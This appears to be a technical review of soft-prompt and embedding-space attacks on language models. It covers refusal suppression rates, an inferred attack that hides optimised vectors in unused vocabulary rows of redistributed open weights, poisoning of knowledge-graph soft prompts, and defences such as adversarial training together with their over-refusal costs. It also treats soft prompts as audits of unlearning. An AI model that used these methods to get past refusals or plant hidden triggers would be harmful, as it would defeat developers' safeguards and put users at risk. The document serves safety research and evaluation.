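Making a model produce a chosen text is different from giving it a new ability. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) reaches opposite conclusions about the two.

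Petrov and colleagues first show that one vector can in principle specify any output. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, there are ten billion ways to assign a one-token answer to each of the ten one-token questions. A one-token prompt can select only ten of those assignments, because there are only ten such prompts. In the transformer they construct, a single vector can select any of the ten billion, because the vector contains the whole table of answers and the transformer looks up the relevant entry. The same method works for longer outputs. For example, the vector (0.3, 0, 0.6) makes the transformer write tokens 4, 1 and 7, where each entry is the token's number minus one, divided by ten.

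No real model is built this way, but real models show some of the same flexibility. LLaMA-7B gave 24,426 different completions when Petrov and colleagues prompted it with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn. When they varied one input vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token completions without trying to find them all.

The limits come from attention. At each position, an attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the positions it reads from. Suppose that, when processing "tomato", a head gives 0.6 to "salad", 0.3 to "onion" and 0.1 to the rest. If a soft-prompt vector in front of the text attracts half of the attention, these weights become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. "Salad" still gets twice as much as "onion", and no choice of vector can change that. For a soft prompt of one vector s, the head's output at position i becomes

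tᵢ′ = aᵢWs + (1 − aᵢ)tᵢ,

where tᵢ is the original output, aᵢ is the share of attention that goes to s, and W is one of the head's fixed matrices. The soft prompt shrinks the original output and adds some amount of the constant vector Ws. Fine-tuning can change the attention weights themselves.

Petrov and colleagues tested this with prefix-tuning, which is more powerful than prompt tuning because it sets vectors at the first few positions of every layer. If prefix-tuning cannot do something, a soft prompt in front of the text cannot do it either. They trained a tiny transformer to sort numbers in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. It sorted in descending order with 85% accuracy after fine-tuning, but with 0% accuracy after prefix-tuning.

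Prefix-tuning worked much better when the model had already learned the task. Petrov and colleagues trained another small model to sort numbers in ascending order, sort them in descending order, add one to each or add two to each, without telling it which task to perform. It picked each task about a quarter of the time. With a suitable prefix, it performed the chosen task with 90 to 98% accuracy. A prefix also got a deeper model to combine two learned tasks, sorting and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. Accuracy was only 1% on a task that required counting repeated numbers, which none of the four training tasks involved.

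This explains why the French example should work. Web text includes English sentences followed by French ones, so a model trained on it can already write French. The soft prompt only has to make French output more likely.

The limit is less strict in a full-sized model than in a single layer. Petrov and colleagues show that a prefix in one layer can shift attention in the next, though in a more restricted way than fine-tuning can. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes significantly change attention patterns in language models, with longer prefixes changing them more, and attributes prefix-tuning's poor results to other causes. The two findings may be compatible, since a pattern can change a lot across many layers while the ratios within the first layer stay fixed.

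Other theoretical results also differ on how much a prompt can do. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) proves that prefix-tuning a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, construct soft prompts that make even a one-layer attention network with random weights approximate a wide class of functions. They describe a trade-off between the number of vectors in the prompt, the size of those vectors and the width of the network. These results show that a suitable prompt exists, but it may be far longer or larger than any used in practice. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a prompt as evidence about which of its training tasks a model is facing.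 On that view, no prompt is enough for some target tasks, and the weights must be changed.

The experiments on existing skills matter most for safeguards, because refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place and a limit on new abilities therefore offers little protection. Petrov and colleagues also note that their result does not hold for soft prompts placed after the user's text, because those vectors can draw on the text as they pass through the layers. Schwinn and colleagues placed their soft prompts there when they used them to override refusals.

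### Text suffixes, steering and fine-tuning

An adversarial text suffix is a string, often meaningless to a reader, that an attacker adds to the end of a request to make the model comply. Because it is made of real tokens, the attacker can enter it in any chat window, and a suffix found on an open model may also work on a closed one. A soft prompt usually has no text equivalent, so it can be used only on systems that accept embedding vectors as input.

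Text suffixes are harder to find than embedding vectors. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best text prompt of limited length is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. They also prove that text prompts of limited length cannot make a fixed model produce every possible set of answers. The hardness result is about the worst case, and practical searches do find useful text prompts. Optimising vectors is not guaranteed to find the best ones either, but the gradient shows how to improve them at each step, whereas a token can only be swapped for another whole token.

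Activation steering is a form of tampering that adds a chosen vector to the model's activations partway through the computation. It can have effects similar to those of an embedding-space input. Fort also tried changing vectors deeper in the model and found that this worked equally well. Prefix-tuning is tampering too, since it sets vectors in every layer.

Fine-tuning affects how a model processes every later input until someone changes the weights back, whereas a soft prompt affects the model only while it is part of the input. Testing a model with soft prompts therefore adds no information to the model's weights, although the soft prompt itself may contain information from the optimisation.

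### Systems that accept vectors

People who run a model themselves can supply vectors, and so can remote users if the server accepts them. Petrov and colleagues mention calls for companies that host models to accept prefixes from customers, because adapting a model with a prefix takes few resources. A company that did so would give its customers part of the access that people who hold the weights have.

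Operators can also use soft prompts. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, found that over 80% of 1,200 commercial applications could be made to reveal their hidden instructions. Their defence adds an instruction to keep the hidden text secret, followed by a soft prompt that strengthens the model's attention to that instruction. It prevented leaks about as well as the best existing defences and left the applications over 33% more usable on average. The operator supplies the vectors, and users still send only text.

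Many systems create vectors from data other than text. A model that accepts images typically has an encoder that turns each picture into vectors, which enter the language model among the text embeddings. Models that accept sound can work in the same way. Fort argues that such inputs let an attacker control the vectors directly, which is true of someone who controls the encoder's output. Someone who only uploads a picture controls its pixels, and can reach only the vectors that the encoder produces from some picture. Those inputs still form a continuous range much larger than the vocabulary.

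Some retrieval systems, which look up documents to help a model answer, also pass the model those documents as vectors. Whoever controls the document store or the encoder then has some control over the model's input. *BadSKP* (Lyu, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that look up part of a knowledge graph, a database of facts about how things are related, and condense it into a soft prompt. The model receives the soft prompt along with the same facts as text.

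A soft prompt can protect these systems against instructions planted in the text of the graph, but an attacker can also manipulate the soft prompt. Lyu and colleagues planted a disruptive instruction in one entry and asked ten questions about that entry. Three systems that use only text refused to answer, while two that add a soft prompt answered correctly. In one of these two, replacing the soft prompt with random numbers or zeros brought the refusals back, so the protection came from the content of the soft prompt. An attacker can change that content without supplying a vector, because the system produces the soft prompt from data in the graph. Lyu and colleagues added entries with fluent, plausible descriptions, which shifted the soft prompt enough to make the systems refuse or give irrelevant answers.

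### An unused row as a storage slot

A soft prompt can also be supplied through text. Lester and colleagues point out that prompt tuning is equivalent to using a fixed prompt of special tokens and training only their embeddings. If someone writes the optimised vectors into rows of the embedding matrix, the model looks them up when the corresponding tokens appear in its input, as it does for any other token.

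Many released models have suitable rows in the form of reserved placeholders and severely under-trained tokens. These tokens hardly ever occur in normal text, so overwriting their rows would not affect ordinary prompts in a model with untied embeddings. In a tied model, a poorly chosen vector could make the token appear in unrelated answers. A soft prompt of ten vectors would take ten rows, and a user would invoke it by typing the ten strings in order.

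Someone who redistributes an altered copy of an open-weight model could therefore store any vector in an unused row. If a company then hosted that copy, a user who knew the right string could deliver the vector through a chat window, without the control over the model's input that this normally requires. In Llama 3.1 8B, one vector was enough to reproduce 1,568 tokens of text, which indicates how much a row might hold. This attack is inferred from how the embedding lookup works, not demonstrated in an experiment with a released model.

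This works only if the tokenizer converts the string into the intended token. A token that no text produces would be useless unless the distributor also changed the tokenizer. A service could block reserved placeholders by treating them as plain characters in users' messages, but that would not stop an under-trained token made of ordinary letters.

Altered vocabulary entries can also spread from one model to another. *The Trojan in the Vocabulary* describes a sabotaging token that stays harmless until another developer transplants it into a different model.

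If the original release is available, an altered row is easy to find by comparing its embedding matrix with the later copy's. In an untied model, further training on ordinary text should at most shrink an unused row, so a row that has grown or changed direction would need an explanation. This comparison is impossible if the model's first public copy already contains the stored vector.

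## Embedding-space inputs and refusal training

In tests on open models from 2023 and 2024, soft prompts overcame refusal training with little compute. Refusal training doesn't remove a model's knowledge, so a soft prompt only has to make the model answer instead of declining. The tests are good evidence that refusals disappear, but much weaker evidence that the resulting answers are correct or useful.

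### The first measurements

Schwinn and colleagues tested four models of about 7 billion parameters on 520 harmful requests. Only two, Llama 2 and Vicuna, are chat assistants. The other two are LlamaGuard, a classifier that flags unsafe conversations, and a base version of Mistral 7B, which has no refusal training. Llama 2 was the hardest to attack successfully.

They first optimised a separate soft prompt for each request. When they counted one answer per request, the attack succeeded against Llama 2 on 54 to 69% of requests, depending on the length of the soft prompt. They also collected about twenty answers per request during the search and counted a success if any passed, which raised the rate to between 89 and 100%. For the other three models, even the single-answer rate was at least 93%.

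Schwinn and colleagues also ran a harder test, of a universal perturbation. They optimised a soft prompt on a quarter of the list and tried it on the other 390 requests. When a success in any of the answers counted, the attack succeeded on 98 to 100% of these requests in all four models. With the final soft prompt alone, it succeeded on 67 to 90% in Llama 2.

Fine-tuning Llama 2 to stop refusing worked on 88.8% of the unseen requests. A universal soft prompt matched that rate in fewer steps and later reached 93.6%. It also needed less memory, although the reported figure of "25%" could mean either a quarter of the memory or a quarter less.

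The soft prompt's lead of about five percentage points depends on stopping the search at a good moment, because success had dropped again by the end. The soft prompt also had the advantage of being optimised on requests from the same list as the test, while the fine-tuning examples came from a different collection. The comparison suggests that a soft prompt is about as effective as a short fine-tuning run and takes less compute, but not that it is more effective.

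### What counted as success

Schwinn and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it contained none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals, so nonsense or a polite change of subject also counted as a success.

The rule probably also rejected some answers that were not refusals. For the Mistral base model, several success rates were 97.7%, which leaves 12 failures out of 520. Schwinn and colleagues list 12 requests that never worked on this model, and every one contains the word "illegal" or "legally". A base model has little reason to refuse those requests in particular, so the phrase list probably included some form of "legal", and an answer that repeated the request counted as a refusal.

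Two further checks assessed the quality of the answers. The text was at least as predictable as the models' normal output, which suggests it was not gibberish, although repetitive text is also predictable. A toxicity classifier gave significantly higher scores to the answers from Llama 2, LlamaGuard and Mistral, but not to those from Vicuna, even though Vicuna's refusals, as counted by the phrase list, had fallen almost to zero. The classifier mainly recognises explicit language and often missed subtler harm, so its scores cannot establish whether Vicuna's answers were harmful.

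Schwinn and colleagues also started each answer with a compliant opening, so the model only had to continue it. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that with such an opening and no soft prompt, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 27.7% of requests. That study used different requests and a stricter judge, but its result suggests that the opening explains only part of Schwinn and colleagues' success against Llama 2.

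Counting the best of twenty answers raises the rate further. An attacker can recognise a refusal and try again, so this is a reasonable way to measure refusal. But it is a poor measure of useful knowledge, because someone who needs the answer usually can't tell which of the twenty is right.

Schwinn and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct, and they acknowledge that their search might make a model invent more. Automated judges do not fully solve the problem. Sheshadri and colleagues used a judge designed to avoid false positives, but after reading the answers, they estimate that in some cases most of the attacks it marked as successful were false positives. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also argues that language-model judges do not measure adversarial robustness reliably.

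The experiments therefore support the claim that soft prompts suppress refusal, but they do not show that soft prompts give an attacker working instructions. Proud and Fram trained models to refuse geography questions. Researchers could test harmlessly whether the answers are useful by overcoming those refusals with a soft prompt and checking whether the model names the right capital.

### Training on shifted embeddings

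Adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model fail, then trains the model to handle them. With text, this search is slow. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, moved the search to the embeddings, where gradients make it fast. Their method, continuous adversarial training, takes a harmful request x and finds a small shift δ to its embeddings that makes a harmful answer ŷ as likely as possible. No vector may move further than a fixed distance ε. The method then adjusts the weights to lower

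L = log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y | x + δ) − log p(b | a),

where y is a refusal, a is an ordinary request and b is a good answer to it. The first term penalises the harmful answer, the second rewards the refusal, and the third keeps the model helpful.

If the shifted request gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.6 and the refusal 0.2, the first two terms add up to −0.51 + 1.61 = 1.10. If training changes the probabilities to 0.01 and 0.9, the sum falls to −4.50, and it could keep falling without limit as the harmful answer became less likely. In early experiments, models that went too far in this direction stopped answering harmless requests, so Xhonneux and colleagues reduce the effect of each of these two terms to almost nothing once it passes a threshold.

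This training often protects against text attacks too. In Mistral 7B, the success rate of adversarial suffixes fell from 87.5% to 17.5%, but requests rewritten by another language model still worked 77.5% of the time, down from 90%. These rates come from 40 requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. One variant of the method gave no real protection without the shifts, so the extra fine-tuning alone does not explain the protection. The method also needed less than a three-hundredth of the computation of R2D2, an earlier defence that trains against text suffixes.

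Swapping one token for another also moves the input to a different point in embedding space, so resistance to small shifts in that space could plausibly help against text attacks. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, prove an upper limit on the error under attack of a simplified transformer that solves regression problems. This limit falls as the distance ε used in training grows. The actual error need not fall with it, and a chat model is much more complicated, so the proof offers a plausible mechanism but no guarantee.

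### Working on the internal activations

Sheshadri and colleagues' latent adversarial training has the same aim but shifts activations in several layers during training. They expect this to generalise better because deeper layers represent more abstract features, so one shift there might correspond to many different attacks.

In Llama 3 8B, combining this method with embedding shifts and further refusal training lowered the success rate of suffix attacks from 19.7% to 0.9%. Further refusal training alone lowered it to 3.9%, so the shifts accounted for only a small part of the improvement. They made more difference when the attacker supplied a compliant opening. In that test, the success rate fell from 48.8% to 13.5% with refusal training alone and to 6.8% with the full combination. The main experiments did not include embedding-space inputs as an attack.

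Representation rerouting involves no search for attacks. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reasoned that a model has to pass through certain internal states to write a harmful answer, whatever made it start. Their method changes those states. Let h be the original model's internal vector while it processes a harmful answer, and h′ the vector in the model under training. For harmful text, the method minimises

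max(0, cos(h, h′)),

and for ordinary text it minimises the distance between h and h′. If h is (1, 0) and h′ is (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.6. Training turns h′ towards (0, 1), where the cosine is 0 and the loss stops pushing. The later blocks then receive a vector pointing in an unrelated direction, and the answer tends to break down into incoherent text.

Zou and colleagues tested two defenses against embedding-space inputs. The first changed the model, and reduced the attack's success rate from 80.4% to 9.6% in Llama 3 8B and from 92.1% to 15.7% in Mistral 7B. The other left the model unchanged and stopped the answer when a small classifier detected a harmful internal state. The better of two classifiers held the same attack's success rate to 12.2% and 13.0%, respectively, but the attacker did not know about the classifier and so did not try to fool it.

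### The cost in refused requests and lost quality

A defence can look strong because it makes a model refuse too much, including harmless requests. The table compares protection against text suffixes with this over-refusal.

| Defence | Model | Suffix attacks that succeed, before and after | Harmless requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous adversarial training | Mistral 7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 0% → 0% |
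| Continuous adversarial training | Phi-3 Mini | 25% → 5% | 2.5% → 35% |
| The same, preference-based variant | Phi-3 Mini | 25% → 0% | 2.5% → 10% |
| Latent adversarial training, combined | Llama 3 8B | 19.7% → 0.9% | 0% → 0.2% |
| Representation rerouting | Mistral 7B | 88.7% → 11.2% | 2.0% → 3.4% |
| Representation rerouting | Llama 3 8B | 44.5% → 2.5% | 2.2% → 6.2% |

The studies used different requests and judges, as the two starting rates for Llama 3 8B show, so readers can't use this table to rank the defences.

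Over-refusal also depends on how harmless requests are worded. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote harmless requests as commands, in the same style as the harmful requests used in training, and a model trained with R2D2 answered only 42.5% of them. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered when the request began with "Could you please". Many standard benchmarks miss this over-refusal because they test models without chat formatting.

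All the over-refusal figures in the table come from harmless requests in plain form. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that such figures do not measure how often a defence refuses harmless content under the conditions it is meant for. A model that refused every input with unusual embeddings would score well in both columns. Testing harmless requests with shifted embeddings would show whether the model still recognises harm or has only learned to reject unusual inputs.

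A model's answers can also get worse without the model refusing more. When Fu and Wang applied continuous adversarial training to six models, it usually lowered the success of text attacks, but the quality of normal answers fell in every model. They measured quality by how often a judge preferred the model's answer to one from an older OpenAI model. This rate fell from 91.1% to 77.1% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 91.0% to 15.8% for Mistral 7B. They proposed an extra penalty that evens out the strengths of the embedding matrix's main directions, which raised Mistral's rate to 29.1% but lowered their Llama 3 model's rate from 45.7% to 29.7%. Xhonneux and colleagues had reported milder losses, so the size of the loss seems to depend heavily on the details of training.

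### Re-evaluation with stronger attacks

The success rates against representation rerouting were low at first but rose in a later test. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the embedding-space test on the models that Zou and colleagues had released, using the same scoring script and an improved search.

| Test | Mistral 7B with rerouting | Llama 3 8B with rerouting |
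|---|---|---|
| Original search, one answer | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Improved search, one answer | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Improved search, any of twenty answers | 100% | 100% |

Much of the apparent protection was due to a weak search for attacks. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 answers from each model and found one false success, while 3 of 20 supposed failures were successes, so the judge probably did not exaggerate the success rate. Schwinn also helped develop the rival defence, continuous adversarial training, but the test used the original models and scoring script, which makes bias a less likely explanation.

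The 100% rate doesn't show whether rerouting helps, because the same procedure also reached 100% on Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral models without rerouting. The single-answer rates could show this, but Schwinn and Geisler give none for undefended models under the improved search. Rerouting may still make an attack slower or less reliable.

Continuous adversarial training has the same limit. Xhonneux and colleagues found that their trained models resisted embedding shifts within the distance ε better than the originals did. When they removed the restriction on distance, the attack broke every model.

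*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* contains the broadest comparison of refusal defences. It covers nine variants of Llama 3 8B, including the original chat model, one with representation rerouting, one with latent adversarial training and one that its developer had trained to comply with everything. The researchers used five text attacks and six tampering attacks, among which they counted embedding-space inputs. Each attack had to work across many requests, to rule out answer-forcing, in which the optimised input itself supplies the answer.

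Each of the eight safety-trained variants was vulnerable to some of these attacks. Fine-tuning and a commercial multi-turn text attack were especially effective. For every safety-trained variant, fine-tuning was at least as effective as the best of the five text attacks. An attacker with the weights therefore has alternatives to soft prompts, and a defence against only embedding shifts would not block them.

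The same study found that three underlying factors accounted for 96% of the variation in attack success. This might mean that different attacks exploit the same few weaknesses, but nine related models are too few to establish it. It also found no clear correlation between a variant's vulnerability to tampering and its vulnerability to the five text attacks.

### A thin safeguard or a general weakness?

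One explanation for these results is that refusal training changes a model's behaviour only superficially and leaves its abilities intact. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research that compares fine-tuning to a "wrapper" around a stable set of capabilities. If this is right, a small change to the input could stop the model from refusing requests on many subjects at once.

The results for universal perturbations fit this explanation. In Llama 2, a soft prompt of one vector overcame refusals for 89.7% of requests that had not been used to find it. One vector is too small to store hundreds of answers, so most of the content must have come from the model itself.

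The other explanation is that any neural network fails if an attacker can choose its input vectors freely. Image classifiers have the same problem, even though they have no refusals to remove. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers have written over 9,000 papers on such attacks, and someone with full access to an image classifier can still fool it easily. Fort could also make models output random strings, which is unrelated to safety training. On this view, even a model with deeply rooted refusals would fail against an unlimited soft prompt.

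Both explanations are probably partly right. General weakness explains why every model failed once the distance limit was removed, and it means that a complete defence against someone who has the weights is unlikely. It explains less well why a single vector makes a model give fluent answers to hundreds of new requests. Universal perturbations also exist for image classifiers, but they only have to cause a wrong label, which is much easier than producing a relevant answer.

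To help determine whether refusal is unusually shallow or the weakness is general, researchers could find the smallest embedding shift that stops a model from refusing and compare it with the smallest shift that disrupts other trained habits, such as answering in the language of the question. Refusal would be unusually shallow if much smaller shifts disrupted it, while the weakness would be general if all the habits failed at about the same distance. Schwinn and colleagues did not examine the link between distance and robustness, and Xhonneux and colleagues compared defended and undefended models only on refusal.

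A second test would use a model that never learned the subject because its developers had filtered it out of the training data. A universal soft prompt might still make the model sound compliant, but the model should not be able to answer questions about new cases correctly. If its answers scored as highly as those of a normal model, the scoring method would be measuring tone rather than knowledge.

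The models in these experiments have at most about 8 billion parameters, and even those in Fu and Wang's 2026 study date from 2023 and 2024, so the attacks' success rates are a poor guide to how much effort it would take to break a large open model from 2026. Larger models are still exposed to these attacks, but one with better refusal training might require a bigger shift in the embeddings or a longer search. Measuring that added effort would be more informative than reporting another success rate near 100%.

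## Embedding-space inputs as a test of unlearning

A soft prompt that stops a model from refusing should not recover answers that unlearning has removed from the model's weights, so researchers have used soft prompts to test whether unlearning worked. The results are harder to interpret than those for refusal. One input vector can hold hundreds of tokens of text, so a correct answer might come from the soft prompt instead of the weights.

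### Removed or suppressed

Unlearning can remove knowledge of a subject from a model's weights, or it can suppress the knowledge, which leaves it in the weights but stops the model from using it. The model answers ordinary questions on the subject wrongly in either case, so those questions can't show which has happened.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by asking what would have happened if the fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it dated from 1949, and developers had trained a model in that world and then unlearned the date. If unlearning removes the fact, nobody could tell from the final weights which of the two worlds a model came from. Let Y be the true answer, θ the weights after training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal then means

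I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that the weights reveal about the answer. For a fact with two equally likely answers, I lies between 0 (removed) and 1 (fully recoverable). The definition covers only facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge. A model that knows roughly what the organisation is could rule out the year 1200 without having learned the date.

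Nobody can apply this definition directly, because that would require rerunning history. In practice, a tester can intervene on the model in a way that cannot itself supply the fact, then check whether the model produces the fact again. If it does, the weights must have contained it.

Some methods presented as unlearning leave the weights unchanged and only add an instruction not to answer or change how the system picks its output tokens. Embedding-space inputs are not needed to test these methods. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they only mask information, since anyone with the weights can run the model without the added instruction or the changed token selection. Whether methods that do change the weights remove the information is an open question.

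### Harry Potter and the invented authors

Schwinn and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 7B trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They wrote 55 questions with short answers, such as the name of the village near Hogwarts. When asked normally, the unlearned model described a non-existent "Harry Snow series" and gave no name for the village, but with a soft prompt it named Hogsmeade.

The search targeted a compliant opening that stopped before the answer, "Hogsmeade", so the model had to supply that word itself. Schwinn and colleagues checked the output after each of the search's 100 steps and counted a question as answered if the right keyword appeared in any of those outputs. In some runs they also read answers from the model's intermediate layers. For comparison, they sampled 100 random answers per question without a soft prompt.

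| Model and method | Chances per question | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model | 1 | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, repeated sampling | 100 | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, best soft prompt, final layer only | 100 | 25.5% |
| Unlearned model, best soft prompt, all layers | 100 from each layer | 30.9% |
| Unlearned model, soft prompt and sampling together | At least 100 | 38.2% |

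The table compares models scored on one attempt with models scored on a hundred or more. This is why the unlearned model can score 38.2% when the original scored 34.5%, although it surely does not contain more information about Harry Potter. A fair baseline would give the original model 100 attempts too, but Schwinn and colleagues did not report such a baseline.

Sampling alone accounts for most of the effect, raising the score by 24.2 percentage points, compared with 27.3 for the best soft prompt. The difference is about two questions out of 55, and it disappears if soft prompts are limited to the model's normal output. Both gains are slightly overstated because Schwinn and colleagues picked the best sampling temperature and the best soft prompt length on the same 55 questions.

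The sampling result is still good evidence of suppression, and in one respect it is less ambiguous than the soft prompt result, because random sampling cannot insert an answer. However, the model can still guess correctly by chance. A model that knew nothing about a character's year of birth could name 100 different years and be right once, but 100 blind guesses would almost never produce an invented name like Hogsmeade.

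Soft prompts look better when attempts are counted individually. When a soft prompt triggered the compliant opening, 9.7% of attempts contained the right answer, compared with 3.6% of the random samples. But the model received the opening as part of its own answer, and an opening that ends just before a name makes a name likely to follow. Schwinn and colleagues did not test the openings without the soft prompts, so it is unclear how much the soft prompts added.

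The wording and format of the question also matter. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that the same unlearned model revealed all the supposedly forgotten information when they paraphrased the questions by hand and used the standard chat format. The developers' training had apparently suppressed the knowledge for only one style of prompt. Chen and colleagues concluded that the model is a poor benchmark for unlearning, despite its popularity.

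Schwinn and colleagues' other experiment used TOFU, a set of questions about 200 fictitious authors. They trained Llama 2 7B on the invented facts, then used two methods to make it unlearn 1% of them. Both methods use gradient ascent, which is ordinary training in reverse and makes the correct text less likely. One also trains the model normally on the facts it should keep.

The score measured the overlap between the words in the model's answer and those in the true answer, from 0 to 1. Without an attack, it was 0.28 for one method and 0.26 for the other. With soft prompts, it rose to between 0.49 and 0.54, again for the best of many outputs.

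Word overlap is a weak measure of factual knowledge. If the true answer is "The author was born in Lima", the answer "The author was born in Oslo" shares five of its six words and scores 0.83. Gradient ascent can also damage a model's fluency, so a soft prompt that only restored normal sentences about authors would raise the score. Testing a Llama 2 model that had never seen the invented facts would have shown how much of the overlap comes from style alone.

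### How an input can carry the answer

Answer-forcing, in which the optimised input itself supplies the answer, can happen whenever the search uses the answer as its target. If a researcher searches for a soft prompt that makes "Lima" the likely answer to where an invented author was born, even a model never trained on text about that author can answer "Lima", because the researcher's search put the answer into the prompt.

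Chen and colleagues measured how serious this problem is. For each TOFU question, they searched for a soft prompt that made the model produce the complete true answer, and recorded how many vectors the prompt needed. They did this for models that had learned the facts, models that had learned and then unlearned them, and models that had never learned them. If the number of vectors measured knowledge, the models without the facts should have needed more.

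| Model | Vectors needed, Llama 2 7B | Vectors needed, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never taught the facts | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Taught the facts | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Taught, then unlearned (range over seven methods) | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but the numbers varied widely from question to question, so the test could have missed a small real difference. When Chen and colleagues let the search run longer, one or two vectors were enough to produce every answer in every model. Success in this test is therefore not evidence of what a model knows. The same method also produced random strings that no model could have memorised, with 150 characters from a single vector and over 400 from ten.

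The paper's title goes further than this evidence supports. Chen and colleagues put the full answer in the target and searched separately for each question, the setup most open to answer-forcing, whereas Schwinn and colleagues kept the answer out of the target. Schwinn and colleagues' result might have other faults, but Chen and colleagues did not show that the soft prompts behind it contained the answers.

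Text prompts can leak answers too. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, tried an attack in which another language model writes and improves the prompts. They could detect the prompts that stated the answer outright, but they had no reliable way to screen out those that only hinted at it, so they dropped the attack.

### Controls against answer-forcing

The simplest control is to keep the answer out of the target. For TOFU, Schwinn and colleagues used the same target for every question, "Sure, the answer is", which contains no information about any author and so cannot steer the search towards "Lima" over "Oslo". Some information can still enter afterwards if the researcher uses the answer key to pick the best of many outputs. Picking one output from 100 supplies at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, which is enough to choose the right year from a century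 but far too little to spell out a long answer.

A universal perturbation offers stronger protection if the researcher tests it on questions that were not used in the search. In a separate test by Schwinn and colleagues, a soft prompt optimised on a quarter of the Harry Potter questions got the model to answer 12 of the other 42 (28.6%). On TOFU, their table gives overlaps of 0.46 to 0.52 for new questions, although the text beside it gives 0.41. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies the same control to models that read images. It optimises a single change to the images on one set of questions, tests it on another, and counts only the correct forgotten answer as a success.

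Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that a prefix can be long enough to contain the answers even when the same prefix is used for every question. They examined an earlier attack in which a 100-token text prefix raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% on about 1,300 multiple-choice questions. Choosing one of four options takes 2 bits, so they estimated that the attack needed 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits of information. A 100-token prefix from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, which is enough to encode those answers.

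Their estimate is somewhat high, because guessing already gets a quarter of the questions right. In theory, about 380 bits would be enough to raise accuracy from 25% to 55%. But having room for the answers does not explain how they could get into that prefix, because the search for it used fewer than ten questions and had no access to the answers to the rest.

Feng and colleagues then gave a prefix indirect access to the answers. They trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, then optimised the prefix using this model and seven of the questions. Adding the prefix before questions raised the original small model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They interpret this as the prefix injecting knowledge, but it may instead have made the original model better at using what it already knew. A prefix optimised without the memorised answers would have helped to separate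 these explanations. Under either explanation, a higher score on new questions does not prove that unlearned knowledge has come back.

The answer format can also make test results misleading. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, an optimised prefix brought accuracy to 53.9% when the model chose a letter, but to 26.3% when it wrote the answer out. Someone who wants to use forgotten knowledge would usually need the written answer.

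The remaining control is to run the same procedure on a model that never learned the facts. If that model's score also rises, the procedure is supplying the answers or exploiting patterns in the questions. Chen and colleagues used this control for soft prompts, and Deeb and Roger used it for fine-tuning. None of these studies combined all three controls in one soft prompt experiment.

### Sixty-five unlearned models

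*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* applied the universal control on a larger scale. The researchers used eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B to target biology knowledge that could be used for harm. They saved eight versions from each training run and added one released model, for a total of 65. Then they attacked each model with the five text attacks and six tampering attacks from their refusal tests.

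Again, every attack had to work for any question, to rule out answer-forcing. The searches for attacks other than fine-tuning used 64 questions that the researchers had set aside.

They graded each method by an unlearning score, which rewards lost knowledge in the target subject and penalises lost ability elsewhere:

S = [(W − W′) − (G − G′)] / (W − 0.25).

W is the original model's accuracy on the biology questions, G is its average on three general tests, and W′ and G′ are the same figures after unlearning. The 0.25 is the accuracy expected from random guessing. For representation rerouting, which the researchers adapted from a method for protecting refusals, biology accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.26 and the general average from about 0.65 to 0.64. The score is therefore (0.44 − 0.01)/0.45, or 0.96, close to the ideal of 1.

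The table shows accuracy on the biology questions for the original model and three of the eight methods. RMU redirects the model's internal vectors. ELM, short for erasure of language memory, trains the model to respond like someone without expertise in the subject.

| Model | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0 |
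| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |

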